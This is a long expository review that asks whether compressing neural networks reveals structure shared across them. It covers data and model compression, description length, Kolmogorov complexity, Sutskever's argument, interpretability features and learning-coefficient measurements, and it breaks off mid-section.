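# Does Compressing Neural Networks Reveal Shared Structure in What They Learn?

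## What is being compressed, and what "shared structure" could mean

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, such as the next word of a text or the right label for a photograph. The loss measures how poorly the outputs fit the examples. When a trained network receives an input, each layer combines the incoming numbers with its weights and passes on a new list of numbers, called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations depend on the input.

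Neural networks have two well-known links to compression. A network that predicts data well can be used to compress that data, and engineers can often shrink a trained network to a fraction of its size with little change in its test scores. Many people infer from this that different networks learn the same structure, but the inference combines several claims that need different evidence, and it uses "compression" in more than one sense. They reason that a network that compresses its data must have learned the regularities in the data. If the network itself can then be shrunk, those regularities must fit into a small space, and since they belong to the data, other networks should learn the same ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) traces part of this reasoning to Delétang and Rae, who tied the ability to compress to the ability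 to generalise, and to Sutskever, who used compression to explain why learning without labels works.

### Three things called compression

Data compression means describing data in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities. How well a model can compress data is determined by how well it predicts that data. If the model gives the next symbol a probability P, an ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for that symbol, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. The loss that language models minimise in training is the average of this number over a text, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, so a lower loss means a shorter compressed file. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that a transformer, the network design behind current language models, compresses Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for the standard compression program gzip.

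The data need not even be text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and mostly text in its training data, to compress pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC reached 58.5% and 30.3%. Those percentages leave out the 70 billion weights that anyone unpacking the files would also need. (Description length, the total for model and data together, puts them back in.)

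Researchers usually use perplexity to report how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Model compression means making the trained network itself smaller. Engineers have four main ways of doing it:

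- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a coarse grid. On a grid of step 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. In practice the change is often from 32 bits per weight to 8 or 4, according to *Compression Trinity* (2026).
- Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. A rule that drops every weight smaller than 0.05 in size keeps 0.237 and turns −0.012 into 0.
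- Low-rank approximation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers; its rank-50 version needs 50 × (1,000 + 1,000), or 100,000.
- Distillation trains a small student network to match the outputs of a larger teacher. If the teacher rates a picture 70% dog, 25% wolf and 5% cat, the student learns to reproduce all three numbers instead of the bare label "dog".

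A network's compressibility is how far it can shrink before its loss rises by some fixed amount, and it can depend heavily on the compression method. *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (2026) describes a memory network that recalls its stored patterns perfectly with only 2 bits per weight but gets markedly worse once pruning removes a tenth of the weights.

The third use of the word concerns activations. A layer with 2,000 neurons turns each input into a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, and many inputs form a cloud of points. The cloud may spread in all directions or lie nearly flat. A common measure of this is the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the cloud's variance along its i-th main direction. A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has an effective rank of 10, and one stretched along a single line has an effective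 rank of 1. People call representations compressed when such a number falls.

The effective rank of a model's activations can rise as well as fall as the model improves. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked it through the training of OLMo and Pythia, two families of language models with published snapshots from training. The activations first collapsed onto a few directions, then expanded two- to threefold, then contracted again. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so for a long stretch the models got better at compressing text while their activations took up more dimensions. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same drop, recovery and late decline in Pythia-1.4B, using a different measure of dimension.

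The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. In one training run of the image network DINO, *IdEst* (2026) found that the effective rank rose while the intrinsic dimension fell. Intrinsic dimension counts the independent ways of moving within the cloud. A coiled wire, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one, although it occupies three dimensions of space. Other researchers call a representation compressed when inputs of the same class cluster tightly, or when the activations retain little information about the input. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) compared these two properties in around 500 models. Tighter clusters mostly went with more retained information, but under some training settings they went with less.

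### A network that memorises a table

A small example shows the difference between compressing data and compressing a model. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where results wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. The networks trained on a fifth of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible multiplications. At first they memorised the training questions, answering all of them correctly and failing on the rest. Much later, some networks abruptly began to answer the unseen questions correctly too, which researchers call grokking.

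The training set holds about 2,550 answers, each one of 113 possible values, so a plain list of them takes about 17,400 bits. Once the memorising network predicts every answer with certainty, the answers need no further bits, but only because the list is now stored in the weights. As DeMoss and colleagues point out, a lookup table achieves no compression overall, because the model is as long as the data it replaces. The rule "multiply and take the remainder", by contrast, fits into a line of code, however many multiplications it covers.

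Measurements match this arithmetic. DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights and lowered their rank as far as they could while keeping the loss within a fixed tolerance, then ran the result through a standard file compressor. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised the training data and fell when they found the rule. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties or added noise that discourage needlessly complex weights) never found the rule, and their compressed size stayed large. A network with a perfect score on the training data may therefore have weights that compress well or hardly at all.

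The same holds for images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) assigned random labels to the photographs in a standard dataset, so that a network could only memorize them. More photographs required a larger network. With the true labels, networks of widely differing sizes could fit the data.

### What a network holds inside

An input's representation is the pattern of activations it produces. Researchers look within it for features, which are directions or components that respond to one recognisable property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes features in an image classifier that respond to curves of a particular orientation, and one that responds to a dog's head seen from any angle. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out one task. In the same classifier, a circuit builds a car detector from wheel and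 window detectors.

Neurons often don't correspond to single features. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied one explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Its small test networks fitted five features into two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon, as long as each feature was rarely present.

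*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which a single number represents two features. The number is +1 when a text is in French, −1 when it mentions a dog, and 0 when neither holds. A reader can recover both facts from the number, except when a French text mentions a dog and the two contributions cancel. If each property independently occurs in one text in a hundred, this happens in one text in ten thousand. The scheme depends on the features being rare, and it means that activations with fewer measured dimensions do not necessarily carry fewer features.

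Researchers separate such overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs. The description is "compact" only in the sense that few features are active at once, since the dictionary itself is far larger than the layer it describes.

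### Four claims

With this vocabulary, the popular inference splits into four claims of rising strength:

1. Trained networks contain regularity that lets them be compressed.
2. What survives compression is what the network's behaviour depends on.
3. Separately trained networks contain the same structure.
4. That structure corresponds to concepts a person can read, or to understanding.

If no method could find a pattern in the weights, that would count against the claim of regularity. It would also count against the claim if a network that had memorised random labels compressed as far as one trained on real labels, because the savings would then come from unused capacity and not from anything the network had learned. Part of every network may be noise. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) separates the weights of three kinds of trained network into signs and magnitudes, and finds that the magnitudes compress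 well but the signs look like coin flips, most of them unchanged from their random initialisation.

The claim about behaviour fails if a compressed network keeps its score on one test but loses abilities that the test does not cover. This is a real concern because, as von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) observe in *UniComp*, much of the compression literature relies on perplexity and factual multiple-choice questions. They used a common method to reduce the weights of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits each, and the model kept 99.9% of its score on knowledge tests but 81% on reasoning tests. When they pruned half of its weights instead, it kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score.

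It would also fail if the part that compression keeps were dispensable. Li and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the activations of OLMo-2 7B. They kept only the ten directions with the most variance, and the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 97% to 15.5%. When they deleted those ten directions and kept everything else, accuracy was 96.6%, so the answers did not depend on the deleted directions.

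"The same structure" in separately trained networks could mean at least four things: the same answers to new inputs, the same inputs lying close together in activation space, the same features and circuits, or the same directions in the weights. Two networks can match in one respect and differ in the rest. Olah and colleagues proposed, as an openly speculative claim, that analogous features and circuits form across models, which they called universality. Evidence of similar representations has since accumulated across random starts, across architectures, and even between vision and language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence and adds that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of similarity measure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). Finding equally capable networks with different internals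 would count against convergence, and so would finding that networks with nothing in common score just as high on similarity.

Attri and Guth's experiment suggests that sharing may come from patterns in the labels. They trained twenty networks from different random starts. When the labels were true, the networks largely agreed about photographs they had never seen. With random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones. However, Attri and Guth compared only outputs, and networks that give the same answers may still compute them differently.

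The most demanding claim is that the shared structure consists of readable concepts, and it can fail in two ways. A network may rely on a feature that people have no concept for. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before any chemist does. Or a feature may have a clear description but play no part in the network's computation. Shi and colleagues therefore grade the evidence in six levels. At the lowest, a procedure can recover information about a property from the activations. At the highest, an account in terms of features correctly predicts what the network does in cases that weren't used to build the account. They also report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score is weak evidence by itself.

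A more direct test is to change a feature and see whether the behaviour changes as the feature's description predicts. Templeton and colleagues succeeded with a number of features, but wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Understanding requires more than passing this test. Some of their features respond to lying and deception, for example, but they warned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

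## The argument that compression forces a network to find structure

The expectation of shared structure rests on a theoretical argument that starts from the link between prediction and compression. A short encoding is possible only if the data contain regularities, so a network without room to store the data must represent those regularities. Because the shortest description of a dataset is nearly unique, networks that compress the same data well should come to resemble one another. Theorems support the steps about prediction and regularities. Most of the dispute is over the steps about limited room and uniqueness.

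### From prediction to short files

A symbol with probability p ideally takes −log₂ p bits, which is rarely a whole number, but arithmetic coding gets within two bits of the ideal total for a whole file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first symbol a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice of the symbol that occurs, divides that slice among the possible second symbols in the same way, and repeats this to the end of the file. In a worked example from Delétang and colleagues, the letter A has a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The letter I has a probability of 0.6 after an A, which narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36, a width of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. Any number inside the final interval identifies the text, and a wide interval contains numbers with few binary digits. The receiver recovers the text by running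 the same model and retracing the steps.

Researchers can estimate the compression rate from the model's loss without running the encoder (*Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, 2026).

A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding an "e" to a text lengthens the compressed file by two bits, the compressor has in effect assigned "e" a probability of 1/4. Delétang and colleagues used this to complete half-finished photographs with gzip, and the pixels it generated were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

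None of this was new in 2023. Claude Shannon proved the underlying theorem in 1948, and what *Language Modeling Is Compression* added was chiefly its measurements on images and sound. (Its results table gives Chinchilla 48.0% on photographs and 21.0% on speech, a little worse than the figures in its abstract but still ahead of PNG and FLAC.)

### Why short files need regularities

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. A compressor can do well on some strings only by doing badly on others, and it does well when the data have the patterns it was built or trained to exploit. Every language model that Delétang and colleagues tested made random data longer. A small transformer that they trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text to 17% of its original size but expanded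 photographs to 216% of theirs.

When a model compresses new data far below their raw size, the data have patterns and the model's predictions reflect them. The patterns may be shallow, though. Gzip shrinks Wikipedia to a third of its size mostly by exploiting repeated strings of characters.

### Paying for the model

Memorising the training data would be a loophole, and the two-part code closes it by charging for the model as well as for the data:

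L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model H, and the other term is the number of bits needed to encode the data x once the receiver has that model. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) describe a sender, Alice, who transmits a model to Bob and then the data encoded with it. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total.

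Take the complete table of addition modulo 113. It has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and each costs log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits, which makes about 87,000 bits. One line of Python prints the same entries:

`print(*((a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)))`

That is 59 characters, or 472 bits. A model that reproduces the table using at most 1,000 bits must contain something equivalent to the rule.

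A network with more capacity needs to find less structure. Since a + b equals b + a, a model that has learned only this symmetry can drop nearly half the table and store the remaining 6,441 entries in about 44,000 bits. A network with room for 50,000 bits would have to find some regularity, but it could fit the whole table without learning to add.

Large language models don't seem to lack capacity. Delétang and colleagues counted two bytes for each of Chinchilla's weights, and when they included the model in the compressed size, one gigabyte of Wikipedia came to about 140 gigabytes. By that count, a model of this kind starts to save space only on terabytes of data.

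Defenders reply that two bytes per weight greatly overstates what a network has learned, because Alice doesn't have to send the weights. She and Bob can start with identical untrained networks. She uses hers to encode the first piece of data for Bob, both train on that piece, and they repeat this until the data run out. Bob then has the trained network too, and Alice has sent only the encoded data and a short training script. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called prequential coding, to estimate the information in a network as the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss averages half a bit above its final value over ten million tokens, the estimate is five million bits, whether the network has a million weights or a billion. The paper treats this estimate as a heuristic, and a stricter method usually gave figures several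 times smaller. On web text, chess games and small images, the stricter method put only a tiny fraction of the total information in the model.

This answers the objection that big networks cannot be compressing anything, but it doesn't establish that they had to compress. The estimate describes how much a network absorbed and doesn't limit how much it could have stored. For example, the networks that Attri and Guth trained on random labels had room to memorise every label.

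### The shortest program of all

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. In Python, the addition table has a complexity of at most 472 bits. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does this when given a second string y as input.

Changing the programming language changes the complexity of x by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program in one language also runs in another if an interpreter comes with it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor based on program length. It averages the predictions of all programs, giving a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Its total loss on any data exceeds that of any program by at most that program's length in bits.

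If the data have one best description, better compressors should get closer to it, and therefore closer to each other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that capable networks converge on one representation of the world, is based partly on this kind of reasoning.

### Sutskever's two datasets

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied these ideas to learning without labels in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley. The blog post *theory unsupervised learning* gives the talk's title as "An Observation on Generalization". He wanted to explain why a network trained on one goal, such as predicting the next word, gets better at others. For labelled data, theorems guarantee that a low error on enough training examples carries over to new examples from the same source. Sutskever had seen no comparable guarantee for unlabelled data.

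His argument starts with a compressor that receives two datasets, X and Y, joined into one file. A good compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the compressed joint file should be no longer than the two files compressed separately. The saving, K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y), measures what the datasets share. Suppose X is the addition table modulo 113 and Y the multiplication table. Separate Python programs for them take 472 and 456 bits, and a single program that prints both takes 552, a saving of 376 bits. Some of that saving comes from wording that any two Python programs have in common, such as "print". The rest comes from structure the tables share, which is the loop over all pairs and the reduction modulo 113. Stored as lookup tables, the two datasets take about 174,000 bits in total, whether joined or separate. Stronger compressors find more of what datasets share, according to the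 summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*.

Now let X be a large body of unlabelled data and Y the task that matters. A learner that reached K(Y | X) would have extracted everything in X that helps with Y. If X turned out to be useless, no other method could have done better, apart from a small constant. Sutskever called this having low regret. Networks can't easily consult an entire dataset while they make a prediction, but he argued that compressing X and Y together works about as well, and ordinary training on pooled data does this if one leaves out the cost of the weights. (The blog post considers the detour through K(Y | X) unnecessary, since someone who holds both datasets should simply look for the shortest program that produces both.)

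Sutskever then claimed that large networks trained by gradient descent approximate the ideal compressor, and do so better as they grow. His example was iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model trained to predict the next pixel of an image. Its representations worked well for classifying images, but he acknowledged that the theory doesn't explain why a linear classifier could identify the classes from them.

A theorem by Zakerinia and colleagues, which Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) review in *Beyond the Black Box*, makes part of this argument precise. It bounds the gap between training error and true error across several tasks by the number of bits needed to encode all the task models jointly. With ten tasks, 1,000 examples each and 1,000 bits per model, the bound is 0.59. If training finds structure that lets all ten models share 900 of those bits, the joint code shrinks from 10,000 bits to 1,900 and the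 bound falls to 0.26.

Sutskever's argument concerns what two datasets share when one compressor handles both. People often infer from it that two networks trained on similar data will share structure, but that inference also needs the uniqueness premise.

### Does training look for short programs?

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will stop. Gradient descent only adjusts weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, without trying to find the shortest program. Sutskever answered that a deep network is itself a small computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and that training searches through the programs this computer can run.

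Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives that answer some mathematical support. Many networks train with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so keeps their norm, or overall size, small. Musat proved that, for a function f, the smallest norm of any network that computes f approaches

K(f) / log₂ K(f)

when f is very complex. Here the norm is a sum of powers of the weights, in units of the smallest non-zero weight allowed. The proof goes in both directions. To turn a network into a program, one lists its non-zero weights and their positions, and each position costs about as many bits as the logarithm of the number of weights. To turn a program into a network, one hides the program's bits in the pattern of which weights are zero, and adds a small circuit that reads the program out and runs it. With a suitably tuned penalty, the best possible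 weights then compress the data about as well as the best two-part code.

The theorem assumes a network that applies the same block over and over, with a memory that can grow without limit, so that it can run any program. The weights must lie on a fixed grid. The theorem covers only the best possible weights, and Musat leaves open whether training gets close to them. Even a program of a million bits is far from the limit. The formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights for a program of that length, but the construction in the proof needs about 375,000.

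Experiments with small networks go against the idea that small weights mean simple programs. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. Even when a network began with a perfect solution, training moved it away from that solution, both with the usual penalties on large weights and with no penalty. A penalty on description length favoured the perfect solutions. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) suggests one reason is that a small weight can carry a lot of information, just as 0.0137 takes more digits to write than 2. Musat's fixed grid limits how finely a weight can vary, which may explain part of the disagreement.

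Penalising description length directly makes the loss surface so jagged that gradient methods struggle on it. Shaw and colleagues designed a smoother objective and hand-built a transformer that solved an algorithmic task and had a short description. This transformer scored well on their objective, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find anything like it.

Defenders of this argument can point out that networks are biased towards simple functions before training begins. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Even a random search among settings that fit the data would therefore tend to find one of these simpler functions. Ebtekar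 and colleagues think that frontier systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but they leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general. There is decent evidence that networks favour some kinds of simplicity, but much less that training approaches the shortest program.

### Short in which language?

Suppose that a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, and so predict that 0 maps to 0. Ebtekar and colleagues give another function, x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19, which fits all three observations but maps 0 to 9. It looks more complicated, but the functions modulo 19 that begin with x³ − 4x² form a family of 361, the same number as the straight lines modulo 19. Someone whose language had x³ − 4x² built in would find the second function the natural choice. One can describe any preference among hypotheses as a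 preference for simplicity by choosing a language in which the favoured hypotheses have short descriptions.

A change of language adds only a constant, as the usual reply points out, but that constant can be large. An interpreter for Python takes far more than 472 bits, so the theorem is almost uninformative about something as small as the addition table. Shaw and colleagues likewise note that the constant in their guarantee becomes negligible only as the dataset grows more complex.

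Ebtekar and colleagues have a better reply. They give up on an absolute measure of simplicity and measure length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to, including programming languages, software and past data. They then prove a limit on how much any predictor can beat the ideal learner at that vantage point. The limit is the amount of information about the data that the predictor's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a small constant.

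This is a good defence of using short programs to guide prediction, but it gives less support to the idea that networks converge. The guarantee limits a learner's loss, and two learners with equally low loss may work quite differently inside. The ranking of programs also depends on the learner's vantage point, so networks with different architectures or earlier training may rank the same programs differently.

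### Structure that no practical compressor finds

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed, perhaps 256 bits, into a long string that looks random, perhaps a million bits. This string has a short description, because the seed and the generator's code together might take only a few thousand bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any model that runs in feasible (polynomial) time, the string takes almost as many bits to encode as a truly random one and contains almost nothing to learn. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved but modern cryptography depends on.

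Finzi and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments with cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify any such rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly mastered rule 15, which produces repeating patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, and they kept improving slowly on rule 54 with more computing power. All three rules are equally short, but the models learned structure from only two of the datasets.

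Failure to compress something is therefore weak evidence that it lacks structure, and this applies to a network's weights too. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip shortened one transformer's weights by only 8%, but this shows little except that gzip is poor at finding patterns in weights.

Defenders can accept all this without weakening their argument much, because no network could have learned a pattern that no feasible computation can detect. Finzi and colleagues therefore add a time limit to the two-part code. Among the models that run within the limit, they choose the one that gives the smallest total code length, and they call that model's length the data's epiplexity. Pseudorandom strings have almost no epiplexity. But the amount of structure in a dataset then depends on the observer's computing power, which is a problem for the claim that the structure is unique.

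### Is there only one short description?

The uniqueness premise is nearly true in one strict sense. A theorem of Leonid Levin's implies that, of the programs that print a given string, at most about a constant times 2^c are within c bits of the shortest. If there were many more, a computer running random bits as a program would print that string often. Strings that are printed often have short programs, so the shortest program would have been shorter to begin with.

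That number grows quickly. An allowance of 20 bits permits a million programs, times the constant, and real networks surely exceed the minimum by much more than 20 bits. The theorem also covers only the number of programs, not how they work, so two compressors that both come close to the minimum may have little in common.

In Rule 54, for example, small patterns called gliders move sideways from row to row and collide in predictable ways. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the intermediate rows first. The direct model did better with little computing power, and the amount of structure it extracted at first grew as computing power increased, as would be expected if it was learning more kinds of glider and their collisions. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly became the better compressor,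 and its description became much shorter. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably learned to apply the rule itself. So networks that compress the same data well may have learned either a set of gliders and their collisions or the eight-bit rule, depending on how much computing power they had.

The order of the data can also matter. According to the forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a listener at Sutskever's talk raised the point that Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on order, whereas the training of a network does. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats that contained the same information. One format gave the moves and then the final position, which follows from the moves by simple bookkeeping. The other gave the position first, so the model had to work out how the game could have reached it. The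 position-first models had a higher loss, meaning they compressed the games less well, yet they had learned more structure by the epiplexity measure. After further training, they solved chess puzzles about as well as the other models and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

Defenders can fairly say that the rule 54 result is unusual. Finzi and colleagues also expect a sudden switch to a short rule to be rare for natural data and realistic budgets, where they expect more computing power to reveal additional structure. Most of the networks that people compare also have similar architectures, similar data in a similar order, and budgets of roughly the same size, so they may well arrive at similar descriptions. But part of the resemblance would then come from how people build and train networks, and the resemblance alone would not show that the data have only one good description.

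## What a trained network's compressibility measures

Researchers can't compute the shortest description of a trained network, so they compress it with a practical method and measure how much it shrinks before its predictions get noticeably worse. People often treat the result as a measure of how much the network has learned. This interpretation has theoretical support and partial experimental support, but the result also depends on how the network was trained and compressed.

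### Compressing up to a tolerance

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measure compressibility by rounding a network's weights. They clip each weight to a range from −m to m and round it to one of a set of evenly spaced levels, choosing m to minimize the damage from rounding. They then find the smallest number of levels that keeps the rise in loss within a fixed tolerance, which they call the critical number of levels. A network that needs 64 levels, or 6 bits per weight, is less compressible than one that needs 16, or 4 bits.

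Without a tolerance, the measurement would mostly reflect noise. Weights keep random digits from their starting values and the order of the training examples, and no file compressor can shorten those. When DeMoss and colleagues ran the compression program bzip2 on the raw weights of their arithmetic networks, the file size barely changed during training. When they removed detail that didn't affect the loss before compressing, the networks compressed 30 to 40 times better.

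The result also depends on the loss and data used to define the tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues point out that language models use much of their capacity to memorise text. A given skill may not need most of what is memorised, so a model that only has to keep that skill could be compressed further than one that has to keep its loss on web text.

### Volume instead of a count of weights

The classical theory of minimum description length predicts that a model with d adjustable numbers, trained on n examples, needs about (d/2) log₂ n bits. This is because n examples typically determine each number to within about 1/√n, and recording a number to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. A network with a million weights and a million training examples would therefore need about 10 million bits.

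This calculation assumes that different weights always give different functions, which is false for neural networks. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Doubling all the incoming weights of such a neuron and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value. Bits that specify choices like these carry no information about the function the network computes.

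Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, replaces the count of weights with a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings around the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). (The full law has another factor, a power of log(1/ε), which matters much less.) The LLC describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. It equals d/2 in the classical case and is smaller when some changes to the weights make no difference.

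Urdshals and colleagues illustrate the law with three loss landscapes over two weights, whose LLCs are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The table gives simple loss functions with the same LLCs, for weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 2⁻⁸ (1/256).

| Loss | Weights within the tolerance | LLC | Bits for both weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of radius 1/16 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| w₁² | a strip with w₁ between −1/16 and 1/16 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
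| w₁⁴ | a strip with w₁ between −1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

The number of bits depends on the fraction of the square that the low-loss region covers. The narrow strip covers a sixteenth, and picking out one part in sixteen takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The wide strip covers a quarter, which takes 2 bits. The disc takes slightly more than the 8 bits given by the formula λ log₂(1/ε), which leaves out the constant c.

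From this Urdshals and colleagues build a two-part code, which charges for the model as well as for the data. In their code, a function that takes up a large volume of weight space gets a short description, and stating it to within a tolerance ε costs about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. The tolerance also lengthens the encoded data by an amount proportional to nε. If ε is about 1/n, that addition stays constant as the dataset grows, and a finer tolerance would make the model's description longer for no real gain. They prove that the total then exceeds the length of an ideal code, one based on the true probabilities, by

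λ log n

to leading order. If the million-weight network had an LLC of 1,000, its description would take about 20,000 bits instead of 10 million.

The best level of complexity depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss of 1.00 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.99 and an LLC of 50. For n examples, the total length is n times the loss plus λ log n, where λ is the LLC. The simpler solution therefore has the shorter total length up to about 43,000 examples, and the more complex one does beyond that. This would help explain why a language model's LLC rises during training, though the theory covers growing datasets, and the evidence for extending it to growing numbers of training steps is experimental.

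The theorem assumes that examples are independent and that the network can represent the true probabilities exactly. Words in a text are far from independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full-length chunk of training text as a single example. They add that the theory doesn't yet cover skills a model gains from fine-tuning.

### From volume to bits per weight

To connect the LLC with rounding, Urdshals and colleagues compare two volumes. Rounding divides weight space into small cells, and each cell has a volume of about h^d if the grid has spacing h. If the cell around the trained weights may be as large as the low-loss region but no larger, the critical number of bits per weight is about

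(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

So at a fixed tolerance, a network with twice the LLC should need twice as many bits per weight.

However, a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the region. For the loss w₁², the formula gives 2 bits per weight, which divides each side of the square into four. Each cell is then 1/2 wide and has the same area as the strip, a sixteenth of the square. But a cell centred on the strip extends to w₁ = 1/4, where the loss is 1/16, sixteen times the tolerance. To fit, the cells must be 1/8 wide, which takes 4 bits per weight, as many as when both weights matter. Reaching the theoretical total of 4 bits requires using all of them for w₁ and none for w₂, which a uniform grid can't do.

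Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that comparing volumes is a "surrogate" for checking that the cell fits. The comparison can also overestimate the bits needed, because rounding moves the weights to a single point, which may have a low loss even if much of the cell around it doesn't. The formula is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the bits that a practical method needs, and its link to compressibility has to be tested.

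### Tests on language models

The tests used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at snapshots from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. Urdshals and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 because the loss curves bend at about that point. This is generous, since it lets the model's perplexity rise by a factor of about 1.65, assuming the usual natural-logarithm units.

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large language model exactly, so the researchers estimated it with a random walk. The walk starts at the trained weights and is pulled both towards low loss and back towards the start. A higher average loss along the walk implies a smaller low-loss region and gives a higher estimate. For the largest model, one estimate took about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics processor.

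As a model trained, its estimated LLC and critical number of levels both rose. Over a large part of training, the relationship between them was close to linear, with an R² of 0.98 or more (1 would be a perfect fit). The fits exclude some snapshots that fall off the line.

The straight line isn't quite what the theory predicts, though. In the formula, the LLC is proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. The paper's introduction describes the relationship as linear in bits, but its results section reports that the number of levels rises linearly. If the formula were right, equal steps in the LLC would give, for example, 16, 32 and 64 levels, whereas a straight line would give 16, 32 and 48. The difference is small over a narrow range. Halfway between 40 and 50 levels, the formula gives 44.7 and the straight line gives 45. A good linear fit is therefore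 stronger evidence that the number of levels rises with the LLC than that the formula is right.

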